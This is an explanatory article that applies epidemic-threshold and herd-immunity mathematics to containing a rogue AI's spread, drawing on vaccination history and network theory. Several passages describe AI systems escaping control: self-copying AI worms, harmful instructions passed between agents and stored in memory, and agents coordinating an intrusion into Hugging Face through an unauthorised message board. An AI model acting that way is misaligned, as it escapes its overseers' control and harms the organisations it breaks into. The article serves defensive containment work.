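# Epidemic thresholds and herd immunity as models for containing a rogue AI's spread

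## What an epidemic threshold is, and what it would mean for a rogue AI to spread

An epidemic threshold is the point at which each case of an infection causes, on average, one new case. Below it, an outbreak ends while it is still small, but above it, cases can multiply until the infection runs short of people to infect. Vaccination works partly by bringing a population below the threshold. Once enough people are immune, the infection cannot keep spreading even among those who aren't. Epidemiologists call this indirect protection herd immunity.

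Computer security researchers have long used the same mathematics to predict the spread of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Li and Knickerbocker point out in *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens* that worms and germs follow similar patterns in how they pass between hosts and how they behave inside them, even though their physical mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

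A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. If such a system can take over computers or recruit other AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), it might spread without limit or it might die out. People may be able to influence which happens by making enough machines hard to take over beforehand.

### The hardening proposal

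The proposal is to have trustworthy AI find and repair weaknesses first, leaving few hosts that an unsafe system could later take over. A host is the unit that an infection occupies, which can be a computer, an AI agent or an organisation. A hardened host is one that the spreading system can rarely or never take over.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this idea in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that aligned AI systems, those that do what people intend, can consume the "free energy" that an unaligned system might have used to grow explosively. Insecure computers are one example of this free energy. Christiano was arguing against the idea that safety depends on a single "pivotal act" by whoever builds powerful AI first. In his view, many ordinary improvements add up.

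Others have since made the case in more practical terms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of defensive AI agents that detect misuse and act before harm spreads. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that every business that uses software harden its defences, ideally within months. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started a programme with about 50 partners to secure critical software before more capable models could be used to attack it. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. That was still the bottleneck in late November, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security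 Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. A repair also protects a computer only once its owner installs the new version.

There are serious doubts about how far hardening can go. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that no program perfectly specifies what people want from it, and that modern software runs across organisations that do not show one another their code, so nobody can verify the whole. Fixing every bug would not stop every attack either. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* comments on a RAND report that considers safeguards against superintelligence feasible. It objects that human attackers have already defeated several of the safeguards RAND lists, and that the work could take years, which would be too long against a fast-moving AI.

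Saxe's objection is strong against a plan to make every machine safe, but weaker against a plan to stop an outbreak from growing. That plan can succeed even if many hosts remain vulnerable. The number that can remain vulnerable depends on how many others each infected host would infect.

### The SIR and SIS models

The standard model, SIR, sorts hosts into susceptible, infected and removed. Susceptible hosts can catch the infection, infected hosts can pass it on, and removed hosts can do neither. A patient who recovers with immunity is removed, as is a computer whose owner has cleaned it and repaired the weakness that let the infection in.

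Two quantities drive the model. The first, β, is the rate at which one infected host infects others when all the others are susceptible. The second is the infected lifetime, L, the average time a host stays infected and able to infect others. A host that causes β new infections a day for L days causes βL in all, and this is the basic reproduction number:

R0 = βL

For example, if each host infected 0.2 others a day and stayed infected for 10 days, R0 would be 2.

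Attempts to spread fail when they reach hosts that are immune or already infected. If a share s of hosts is susceptible, and every host is equally likely to meet every other, then only that share of attempts reaches a susceptible host. The effective reproduction number, R, is therefore R0 × s. In the illustration, R falls to 0.8 if 40% of hosts are susceptible.

The same quantities show why the dividing line sits at exactly 1. Write i for the infected share of the population. New infections arrive at the rate βs for each infected host, and infected hosts leave the group at the rate 1/L. The change in i over time is then

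di/dt = (βs − 1/L) × i = (R − 1) × i / L

The infected share grows if R is above 1, because the bracket is then positive, and shrinks if R is below 1, no matter how many hosts are already infected.

In the SIR model, a large outbreak ends because it depletes the supply of susceptible hosts. With an R0 of 2 and nobody immune at the start, the share of the population currently infected grows until only half the population is still susceptible. At that point R is 1, and the infected share begins to decline. The many hosts infected at the peak continue to infect others as the outbreak shrinks, so by the end about 80% of the population has been infected.

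The SIS model drops the third group, so a host that recovers becomes susceptible again. This happens when somebody wipes a computer and restores it with the old weakness still in place. The threshold is the same, but above it the infection never runs out of hosts. It settles where recoveries balance new infections, at an infected share of 1 − 1/R0, which is half the population for an R0 of 2. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, use this model for harmful instructions spreading among AI agents because they expect operators to reset infected agents occasionally. Whether an outbreak of rogue AI would look more like SIR or SIS depends largely on whether the people who remove it also fix the weakness that let it in.

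### Outbreaks on either side of the threshold

A population with R below 1 is subcritical. It still has infections, and their number is easy to work out. One initial case causes R new cases on average, those cause R² between them, the next round is R³, and so on. The total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5, one case leads to 2 in total, counting itself. At R = 0.9 it leads to 10, and at R = 0.99 to 100. Outbreaks are therefore much larger just under the threshold than well under it, and a defender who estimates R at 0.9 when it is actually 0.99 will see outbreaks ten times larger than planned for. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent formula for a mixed population of AI agents, replacing the single number R with a table of infection rates between agent types.

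These totals are averages, and individual outbreaks vary widely in size. If infected hosts face a constant chance of removal, the probability that the first host infects nobody is 1/(1 + R), or about 53% at R = 0.9. Most outbreaks are therefore tiny, and a few long chains raise the average to 10. The expected total also grows in proportion to the number of seeds, which are infections that start their own chains. A hundred separate releases at R = 0.9 would infect about a thousand hosts without causing an epidemic.

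Chance matters above the threshold too. An outbreak with R above 1 is supercritical, but its first host may be cleaned before it infects anything, and so may the next few. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one host dies out. The first thing to happen to that host is either removal, with probability 1/(1 + R), or a new infection, with probability R/(1 + R). After a new infection there are two chains, and both have to die out. This gives

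q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R)

and for R above 1 the solution is q = 1/R. At R = 2, half of all single introductions go nowhere. A defender might take some comfort from that, but it wears off quickly with repetition: five independent introductions all fail only about 3% of the time. A run of failed outbreaks is weak evidence that R is below 1.

### R does not measure speed

R is the number of new infections per infected host, regardless of how long they take to happen. The speed of spread also depends on L, the average time a host stays infected, because the infected share grows at the rate (R − 1)/L in the equation above. For example, if R is 1.5 and hosts stay infected for 30 days on average, the number of infected hosts doubles about every six weeks. If they stay infected for an hour, it doubles about every 83 minutes. R is equally far above the threshold in both cases, so the same hardening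 would stop either outbreak, but in the second case nobody would have time to do it after the outbreak began.

A rogue AI can persist for a long time even in a subcritical population if each infection is slow to clear. With R = 0.9 and infections that last a year, an outbreak shrinks, but it takes about seven years to halve.

### R0 depends on the population as well as the AI

R0 depends on where an AI system is spreading as well as on the system itself. β depends on the system's skill and on how many weak hosts it can reach, and L depends on how quickly defenders notice it. The same system could have an R0 of 5 in a neglected network and 0.5 in a well-run one. Wu and colleagues therefore treat R0 as something to estimate for a particular deployment, and warn against inferring it from a test in which one agent encounters one harmful instruction.

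R0 may not be constant even in a fixed environment. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI systems that grows when additions outpace losses. If each system works alone, growth depends only on its skill at adding others, and the model has an ordinary threshold. If the systems cooperate, larger groups succeed more often, so a small population can shrink while a large one with the same skills grows. Germs seldom plan together, and the simple formulas above assume that infected hosts do not either.

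### Three meanings of "spread"

Writers on rogue AI use "spread" for at least three processes, each with a different host, so R for one is of little use in understanding the others.

| What spreads | Host | Infection | Immunity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that copies itself | Computer | A working copy runs there and can make more | The system cannot gain control of the computer | Someone shuts the copy down, or it loses its access |
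| An instruction | AI agent | The agent adopts the instruction and passes it on | The agent rejects the instruction, or never receives it | The agent corrects itself, or an operator resets it |
| Access | Organisation | The system holds access that it can use to reach another organisation | Defences keep the system out | Staff find the system and remove all its access |

The first process is closest to a traditional worm. Guan and colleagues (2026) built one for laboratory tests in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. To infect a computer, it had to gain administrative control and launch an independent copy; moving the model's files was not enough. Crawley and Tanaka apply a similar rule, but they count active AI systems, while this table counts computers. In their definition, copying a model adds to the population only if the result is a running system that can help add more. That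 includes an AI running extra copies through somebody else's stolen account, even if it hasn't taken over any particular computer. Air and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish worms that people release on purpose from an AI that copies itself on its own initiative. This distinction doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect the number of initial infections and whether there is a human attacker to try again.

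A harmful instruction can spread between AI agents even if no model moves to another computer. Wu and colleagues treat one agent working in one session as the host. Infection changes the text the agent is working from but leaves its underlying model unchanged. An exposed agent counts as infected only if it accepts the harmful plan and acts on it or passes it on. R0 is then the number of times an infected agent passes the plan on before somebody stops it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts it. A reset agent can receive the same instruction again, so recovery brings no lasting immunity and the process is closer to SIS. Persistent memory makes recovery harder. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes assistants that store a harmful instruction and later write it into a document during an unrelated task, which passes it to another user's assistant without direct contact.

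In practice, it is hard to tell infections from seeds. In 2026 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents taking part in the attack. Some of this may have been contagion, but nobody has established how the agents first converged on the board, and common inputs or independent discovery could explain part of it. Only agents recruited by other agents count towards R. An agent that reached the same plan unaided is a new seed, and blocking messages between agents would not have stopped it.

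Organisations, the third kind of host, are much larger and fewer than the first two. One infected company may contain thousands of infected computers, so R can be well above 1 among the company's machines but below 1 between the company and its suppliers and customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists measures that still block an AI-driven worm's paths: dividing networks into separate segments, repairing software, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen credentials. Segmentation and repair act before the system arrives, by reducing what it can reach or take over. Isolating machines and cancelling credentials mostly act afterwards, by shortening the infected lifetime, L. Since R is a product, halving L lowers R by the same amount as halving the share of susceptible hosts.

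## How large a share of systems must be protected

Suppose defenders leave the infected lifetime alone and work only on reducing the number of hosts that a rogue AI can take over. If they harden a share f of all hosts, and hardening never fails, the share still susceptible is 1 − f, so

R = R0 × (1 − f)

R reaches 1 when the susceptible share is 1/R0. The coverage at that point is the critical coverage:

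f = 1 − 1/R0

With any more than this, the population is subcritical. Because R0 varies between networks, the table covers a range of values.

| R0 | Critical coverage | Share of hosts that can stay unhardened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 15 | 93% | 7% |
| 30 | 97% | 3% |

As R0 rises, critical coverage climbs steeply and then flattens out, which makes the coverage levels at the bottom of the table look easier to reach than they are. When R0 doubles from 15 to 30, critical coverage rises by only about three percentage points, but the number of hosts that defenders can leave unprotected falls by half.

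### Thresholds in vaccination

The idea that immunity in some members of a group protects the others goes back about a century. *Global control of COVID-19* describes a 1923 experiment in which Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a dangerous bacterium. About 97% of the mice died in cages where none were immunised, and 33% died in cages where all were. In cages where a third of the mice were immunised, 57% died. The weighted average of the other two figures is about 76%, so the immunised mice seem to have protected some of their cage-mates.

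*Extracting key information from historical data* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) describes a smallpox model that Theophil Lotz developed in the late 19th century, in which each case causes two more. If vaccination protects half the population, each case causes only one more, and the outbreak stops growing. *Herd Immunity*, by Fine, Eames and Heymann, credits Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975 with recognising the general rule for this threshold. The rule holds if people mix at random and vaccinators choose people at random. In 1971, Fox and colleagues objected that real populations are too uneven for a simple threshold to guide public health. Their objection applies to computers too, since owners don't harden machines at random and machines don't connect at random.

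The formula has been tested longest on measles and smallpox. For measles, *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* considers R0 values from 6 to 60, which would require 83% to 98% of people to be immune. Most of the smallpox estimates that Nishiura and colleagues review lie between 3.5 and 7, and at an R0 of 6 the critical coverage is again 83%.

The World Health Organization at first aimed to vaccinate 80% of people in countries where smallpox was common. Pennington (2021) recounts in *Herd immunity* that India reached that goal in 1973 but still had 88,114 cases that year. He argues that herd immunity does not deserve the credit for eradicating smallpox, because the programme switched to finding cases and containing each outbreak. This worked even where coverage was far below 80%. He thinks herd immunity eradicated only one disease, rinderpest, a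 cattle disease whose unusually good vaccine gave lifelong protection after a single dose. The 80% goal was probably too low anyway. Some vaccinations fail, and at an R0 of 6, 80% coverage would not be enough even if they all worked.

### Imperfect protection

Effectiveness, E, is the proportion by which hardening reduces a host's chance of infection. Hardening a share f of hosts then lowers R to R0 × (1 − E × f), and the critical coverage becomes

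f = (1 − 1/R0) / E

At an R0 of 5, hardening that is 90% effective has to cover 89% of hosts to bring R down to 1. If it is 80% effective, it has to cover all of them, and below 80% even full coverage isn't enough. At an R0 of 15, hardening that covers every host has to be at least 93% effective.

Measles vaccination works close to that limit. One dose is about 93% effective and two doses are 97% effective, according to Wang, Rogers and colleagues (2026) in *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak*. With an illustrative R0 of 15, giving everybody one dose would just miss the threshold, but two doses would reach it at 96% coverage. When R0 is high, a small gain in effectiveness can bring the threshold within reach even if extra coverage alone could not. Protection that lapses over time raises the coverage needed, just as weak initial protection does.

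Hardening can also make a host less dangerous after an attacker has taken it over, for instance by limiting which other machines it can reach. Smallpox vaccination had a similar double effect. In the Indian household data that Nishiura and colleagues analyse, vaccination made people 69% less likely to catch smallpox from an unvaccinated case, and vaccinated people who did catch it were 67% less likely to infect an unvaccinated contact. At an R0 of 5, transmission must fall by more than 80%, so neither effect alone would be enough even if everyone were vaccinated. Together they reduced transmission between vaccinated people by 92%, which would make 87% coverage sufficient. The 92% is a rough estimate, based on only two infections among 421 contacts.

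Fine and colleagues stress that indirect protection depends entirely on reducing transmission. A vaccine that prevented illness without preventing infection or making people less infectious would produce no herd immunity. Similarly, good backups may limit the damage from an attack on a computer, but they don't make the computer harder to take over.

Protection that is 90% effective can work in two different ways. All-or-nothing protection works perfectly in 90% of hosts and not at all in the other 10%, as when a software patch fails to install on some machines. Leaky protection gives every protected host the same partial defence, so each attempt at infection has a tenth of its usual chance of success, as with a detector that misses one attack in ten.

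In a population that mixes evenly, all-or-nothing and leaky protection have the same critical coverage, but leaky protection allows more infections if an outbreak grows despite vaccination. In *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5, which would infect 90% of people without vaccination. When half the simulated population received a vaccine that was 60% effective, 50% of the population caught the infection if protection was all-or-nothing, compared with 63% if it was leaky. People with leaky protection remain at risk at every exposure, and a large epidemic exposes them many times.

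The gap between all-or-nothing and leaky immunity can be wider still when hosts can be infected more than once. *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* models a case where vaccination and past infection both give only partial immunity. If that immunity is all-or-nothing, the total number of infections stays below 1.5 per host however high R0 is, but if it is leaky, the total grows without limit as R0 approaches 2.5.

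Leaky protection may be even weaker against software than these models suggest. The models assume that an infected host spreads its attempts over a large population and seldom meets the same target twice, but a program can try the same few neighbours repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed 88% of the time. A defence that stops 90% of individual attempts could therefore be much less effective over the whole time the attacking host is infected, and the formula should use the effectiveness over that whole period.

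### The cost of falling short

Defenders who protect less than the critical share of systems still limit the outbreak. The share of hosts that an outbreak eventually infects can be calculated from the SIR model.

Let Z be that share. Each infected host makes R0 attempts that would succeed against a susceptible host, and it aims them at random. Over the whole outbreak, the average host therefore receives R0 × Z attempts. The probability of receiving none is exp(−R0 × Z), and only hosts that receive none escape, unless they are hardened. Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, write the result as

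Z = (1 − f) × (1 − exp(−R0 × Z))

Dividing both sides by 1 − f gives the infected share of the unhardened hosts alone, z:

z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

This is the final-size equation. It has no simple algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it by trial and error. The table shows the solutions for an assumed R0 of 5 and perfect protection, where the critical coverage is 80%. They apply if the outbreak survives its first few infections.

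| Coverage | R | Unhardened hosts infected | All hosts infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 89% | 45% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 58% | 17% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 37% | 9% |
| 78% | 1.1 | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 1 | No large outbreak | No large outbreak |

Outbreaks grow gradually as coverage falls below the threshold. A defender who aims for 80% and achieves 78% gets an outbreak that infects 4% of hosts, which is bad but far less than the 99% infected with no hardening. At 70%, an unhardened host is more likely than not to be infected, so the indirect protection is already poor. The result is worse if cleaned hosts become susceptible again, as in the SIS model, because at 70% coverage the infection would persist, with a third of the unhardened hosts infected at any one time.

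Lin and colleagues also separate the infections that vaccination prevents directly, in the vaccinated, from those it prevents indirectly, in everyone else. In their example, with an R0 of 1.2 and a population of 500,000, vaccinating 50,000 people cuts infections from 157,000 to 65,000. Of the 92,000 prevented infections, 15,700 would have been in vaccinated people, so the indirect benefit is nearly five times the direct one.

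That large bonus shrinks as R0 rises. The ratio of indirect to direct benefit is roughly 1/(R0 − 1), so the two are about equal at an R0 of 2. At an R0 of 5, hardening prevents at most one infection indirectly for every four it prevents directly, so most of the benefit goes to the hardened hosts themselves. Herd immunity is therefore most valuable against a rogue AI whose R0 is only slightly above 1.

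### Clusters of unprotected hosts

These calculations all assume even mixing, and without it, high average coverage can be badly misleading. A 1969 survey in Central Java found that more than 95% of people had received smallpox vaccine, well above any plausible threshold. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that the region still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the 5% whom vaccinators had missed, probably because vaccinated and unvaccinated people did not mix evenly. Vaccinators had also repeatedly vaccinated people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, which raised the number of vaccinations without reaching anyone new.

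Suppose, for example, that R0 is 5 and overall coverage is 90%. With even mixing, R would be 0.5, and any outbreak would soon die out. But if one host in eleven belongs to a group with 40% coverage, the rest of the population has 95% coverage, and each part mixes almost entirely with itself, the average is still 90%, yet R inside the group is 5 × 0.6 = 3. An outbreak there would infect about 94% of the group's unhardened hosts. Outside the group, R is only 0.25, so infections that escape don't spread far.

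Measles in the Netherlands has followed this pattern for decades. Orthodox Protestants make up about 1% of the Dutch population, and many refuse vaccination on religious grounds. They tend to live near one another and send their children to the same schools. One such school had 7% vaccine coverage when measles reached it in 1999. Van den Hof, Meffre and colleagues (2001), in *Measles outbreak in a community with very low vaccine coverage, the Netherlands*, found that 133 of the 146 susceptible pupils they studied (91%) caught it. National coverage was then 96%, which they describe as high enough in theory to eliminate the disease.

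Measles broke out again in 2013. *Large measles epidemic in the Netherlands, May 2013 to March 2014* (Woudenberg, van Binnendijk and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,700 cases, 94% of them in unvaccinated people, and estimates that about 30,000 people were actually infected. Vaccination coverage was above 95% nationally but around 60% among orthodox Protestants. Relatively few people outside that community fell ill, as the model would predict. The community is too small to keep measles circulating permanently, so each epidemic ends. Susceptible children then accumulate until somebody brings the virus in again.

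A measles outbreak in west Texas in 2025 reached 762 confirmed cases. Crisp, Milton and colleagues, in *Notes from the Field*, trace its early spread to a close-knit community, mainly in Gaines County. Across Texas, 93.2% of children starting school had received the MMR vaccine, compared with 82% in Gaines County. Rates at individual schools in the county ranged from 46.2% to 94.3%, according to HPN Online's *Disparities Highlighted in MMR Vaccine Uptake by School in Texas, Research Shows*. The state average alone gave little reason to expect an outbreak of that size.

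Local gaps like these can add up to a national problem. In November 2026 the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held for 26 years, according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026). Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) reported more than 5,400 cases that year and 92.4% vaccine coverage among children starting school.

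The equivalent for computers would be an organisation, an industry or a country whose machines are poorly maintained and mostly connect to one another. Defenders would need to know the coverage within each such group, which they couldn't infer from a global figure. Networks with hubs need a separate calculation because some hosts have far more connections than others.

How defenders distribute limited protection also matters. Lin and colleagues repeat an example with 2,000 households of five people and 4,000 doses of vaccine. Vaccinating everyone in 800 households leaves the other 1,200 with no protection. Vaccinating two people in every household uses the same number of doses and also gives the other three some indirect protection. Because of all this unevenness, Fine and colleagues advise health officials to aim for 100% coverage, knowing that they won't reach it, in the hope of passing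 the real threshold, whatever it is.

### Immunity through infection

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists disagreed about what share of people would have to become immune through infection before the virus stopped spreading. Pennington cites a range of about 60% to 72%, which the simple formula gives for an R0 between 2.5 and 3.5. But he notes that the formula assumes everyone is equally likely to catch the virus, which was plainly untrue.

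In 2020 Tom Britton, Frank Ball and Pieter Trapman calculated that differences in age and social activity would lower the threshold from 60% to about 43% at an R0 of 2.5. Gabriela Gomes and colleagues argued that people varied more than this, and that the threshold could be below 20%.

Both groups relied on the same mechanism. An epidemic tends to infect the most susceptible and most socially active people first. Those who remain are harder to infect or meet fewer people, so R falls faster than the number of immune people would suggest. The size of the effect depends on the coefficient of variation, c, which is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. For a common mathematical description of such differences, the gamma distribution, the average susceptibility of the uninfected falls to s^(c²) of its starting value by the time a share s of people remains uninfected. R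 is then R0 × s × s^(c²), and it reaches 1 when the immune share is

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + c²))

At an R0 of 2.5, this gives 60% if everyone is alike, 37% if c is 1, and 17% if c is 2. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how much people vary, which was hard to measure during a pandemic.

The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 proposed letting people at low risk build up immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum replied that this was a "dangerous fallacy" and that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection.

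Later events cast doubt on the lowest estimates. In the Brazilian city of Manaus, a survey of blood donors suggested that about three quarters of the population had been infected by October 2020, yet a severe second wave struck within months. The survey may have overestimated past infections, immunity may have waned, and a new variant could partly evade it, so Manaus doesn't refute the mathematics. Alexei Tkachenko and colleagues identified a further weakness in 2021. People's social activity changes from month to month, so an epidemic that runs out of highly active people may pause only until others become active. Gomes and colleagues still defended a lower threshold in 2022, after fitting their models to deaths in England and Scotland. The mechanism is real, but it did not produce the early, lasting herd immunity some people had hoped for.

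Defenders who harden randomly chosen hosts in advance can't count on this reduction, because they protect the same proportion of easy targets as of difficult ones and leave the average susceptibility of the remainder unchanged. At an R0 of 2.5 they need the full 60%, however much hosts vary in susceptibility. They may need more if the owners of the most exposed computers are also the least likely to harden them, a problem that Fine and colleagues describe in vaccination. They could manage with less if they knew which hosts to protect first.

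Immunity through infection also tends to arrive too late, because an outbreak keeps infecting hosts after R falls to 1. With an R0 of 2.5 and equally susceptible hosts, growth stops once 60% have been infected, but the final total is 89%. A rogue AI spreading this way would gain control of nearly 90% of hosts, at least for a time, while hardening 60% beforehand would have provided the same protection.

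## How highly connected systems lower the threshold

Real hosts seldom mix evenly, because each can reach only some of the others. A computer holds logins for certain machines, and an email account has a limited list of contacts. A host's degree, d, is the number of hosts it connects to, and a hub is a host whose degree is far above average. A few hubs can push R well above 1 even when most hosts have too few connections to sustain an outbreak.

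### Why infection reaches hubs early

Most hosts are not hubs, but following a random connection to one end is much more likely to lead to a hub than picking a host at random, because a host with 300 connections is at the end of 100 times as many connections as a host with three. Infection travels along connections, so it tends to reach hubs within a few steps even if it starts at a host with few connections.

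Once infected, a hub can infect others through its many connections. A node's degree therefore affects both its chance of catching the infection and how many others it can infect, which is why the threshold depends on the square of the degree.

### The percolation threshold

The transmissibility, T, is the probability that infection crosses a given connection before somebody cleans the infected host. Suppose an infected host makes successful attempts on each neighbour at a rate r and stays infected for a time L. It fails to infect a given neighbour with probability exp(−rL), so

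T = 1 − exp(−rL)

For example, T is just under 0.1 at a rate of 0.01 a day for 10 days. T cannot exceed 1, because a host can infect each neighbour only once. Halving L halves R under even mixing, but it may reduce R by much less on a network if T is already close to 1.

The physicist Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* treats an SIR outbreak as a percolation problem. Each connection would transmit the infection with probability T, and the outbreak reaches exactly those hosts that a chain of transmitting connections joins to the first one. The percolation threshold is the value of T above which these chains can join up a large part of the network.

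We can derive the threshold by counting each host's connections, a number called its degree. The share of hosts with degree d is p(d), the mean degree is ⟨d⟩, and the mean of the squared degrees is ⟨d²⟩.

1. A randomly chosen connection leads to a host of degree d with probability d × p(d)/⟨d⟩, since such a host has d chances to be at the end of it.
2. The infection arrived through one of that host's connections, which leaves d − 1 for passing it on.
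3. Averaging d − 1 over the probabilities in step 1 gives (⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩)/⟨d⟩ onward connections.
4. Each of these transmits with probability T, so R = T × (⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩)/⟨d⟩.
5. R is 1 when T = ⟨d⟩/(⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩), and this is the percolation threshold.

The variance of the degrees is ⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩², so step 4 is equivalent to R = T × (⟨d⟩ − 1 + variance/⟨d⟩). Two networks with the same average number of connections can therefore have very different values of R.

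The derivation assumes that connections are random apart from the number each host has, so a host's neighbours rarely connect to one another. Newman checked it by simulating outbreaks on networks of 100,000 hosts. In one case, the threshold was 0.329 by the formula and about 0.32 in the simulations, but 0.558 in an even-mixing model with the same average number of infections per host. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* later corrected part of the theory, showing that the match with percolation is not exact if some hosts stay infected for longer than others, although the threshold is the same.

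### An example with 1% hubs

Suppose 99% of the hosts in a network have 3 connections and 1% have 300. The mean degree is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 300 = 5.97, and the mean squared degree is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 90,000 = 908.91. A host reached by following a random connection therefore has, on average, (908.91 − 5.97)/5.97, or about 151, onward connections. The table compares this network with one where every host has 6 connections.

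| | Every host has 6 connections | 99% have 3, 1% have 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 6 | 5.97 |
| Mean onward connections | 5 | 151 |
| Percolation threshold | 0.2 | 0.0066 |
| R at T = 0.1 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Critical coverage, random hardening | None needed | 93% |

The formula for critical coverage is the same as under even mixing, because random hardening protects hubs and ordinary hosts in equal proportion. Starting with the hubs would require hardening far fewer hosts.

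A small test could miss the danger. A randomly chosen first host has 5.97 connections on average and infects only 0.6 others at T = 0.1, so the spread appears to be below the epidemic threshold. In the next round, each infected host infects 15 others on average, because about half of all connections lead to hubs.

The outbreak would still be smaller than under even mixing, where an R of 15 would mean nearly every host is infected. Solving Newman's equations for this network gives an epidemic that reaches almost every hub but only 16% of ordinary hosts, or about 17% of all hosts. Randomly hardening half the hosts would leave R at about 7.6 but reduce the epidemic to about 4% of hosts. Defenders who harden well under 93% of hosts would therefore still protect most ordinary ones, but they would lose nearly all the unhardened hubs, which may be the most important hosts.

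These figures assume that an infected hub can use all of its connections. Newman considers the case in which transmissibility is inversely proportional to degree, as it might be if busy people had only brief contact with each acquaintance. Epidemics then become impossible on any network of this kind, because a hub infects no more hosts than any other host. Software can make many attempts quickly, so this limit is less natural for a rogue AI than for a germ, but defenders could impose something like it. If controls kept each infected host from infecting more than five others, R could not exceed 5, however large the hubs were.

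### Scale-free networks

A network's degree distribution gives the share of hosts with each number of connections, or degree. In a scale-free network this distribution follows a power law, meaning that the share of hosts with degree d is proportional to 1/d^γ, at least among the well-connected hosts. If γ is 3, hosts with 200 connections are an eighth as common as hosts with 100, and hosts with 2,000 are an eighth as common as hosts with 1,000. These networks are called scale-free because doubling the degree reduces the share of hosts by the same factor at every scale.

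If γ is above 2 but no higher than 3, the mean degree approaches a finite limit as the network grows, but ⟨d²⟩ keeps rising because bigger networks contain bigger hubs. The threshold therefore tends to zero, R0 grows without limit, and the critical coverage for random hardening tends to 100%. If γ is above 3, ⟨d²⟩ also approaches a finite limit, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that the SIR model keeps a threshold above zero.

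The vanishing threshold became famous through a study of computer viruses. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the survivors had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. These survivors infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In a standard SIS model, persistence at such low levels would require every surviving virus to be just above the threshold, which would be an odd coincidence.

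Their explanation, published in 2001, was that the networks viruses spread over have no threshold. They simulated the SIS model on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million hosts, with a degree exponent γ of 3 and a mean degree of 6, and found that infection could persist at any spreading rate if the network was large enough. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* reports that the ordinary threshold returns in networks where very high degrees are exponentially rare.

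An infection that persists at any spreading rate can still infect only a tiny share of hosts. For a low spreading rate, their approximate formula for that share is 2 × exp(−1/(3rL)), where rL is the infection rate along one connection multiplied by the time a host stays infected. The share is about 7% at an rL of 0.1, 0.25% at 0.05, and roughly one host in nine million at 0.02. In a network of a million hosts, the last figure is less than one infected host, so in practice the infection would die out.

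### Calculating the threshold from a map

Defenders who know which hosts connect to which do not need to assume that connections are random. They can write the network as a connection matrix, a table with a row and a column for each host, with 1 where two hosts connect and 0 elsewhere. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is, roughly, the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, extends their 2003 result that an infection in the SIS model dies out if rL is below 1 divided by this eigenvalue.

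Their derivation makes the approximation that infections of neighbouring hosts are independent, so they tested the predicted threshold by simulation on six networks. Infections died out below the threshold and persisted above it. The table gives their eigenvalues for four of the networks and the thresholds calculated from those values.

| Network | Number of hosts | Largest eigenvalue | Threshold for rL |
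|---|---|---|---|
| One hub connected to 10,000 others | 10,001 | 100 | 0.010 |
| Internet operators' networks | 11,461 | 75 | 0.013 |
| Email addresses in the Enron archive | 33,696 | 118 | 0.008 |
| Email addresses at a research institution | 1,049 | 83 | 0.012 |

The networks run by internet operators average 5.7 connections each. If every network had the same number, the threshold would be about 0.175. The uneven spread of connections lowers it by a factor of 13.

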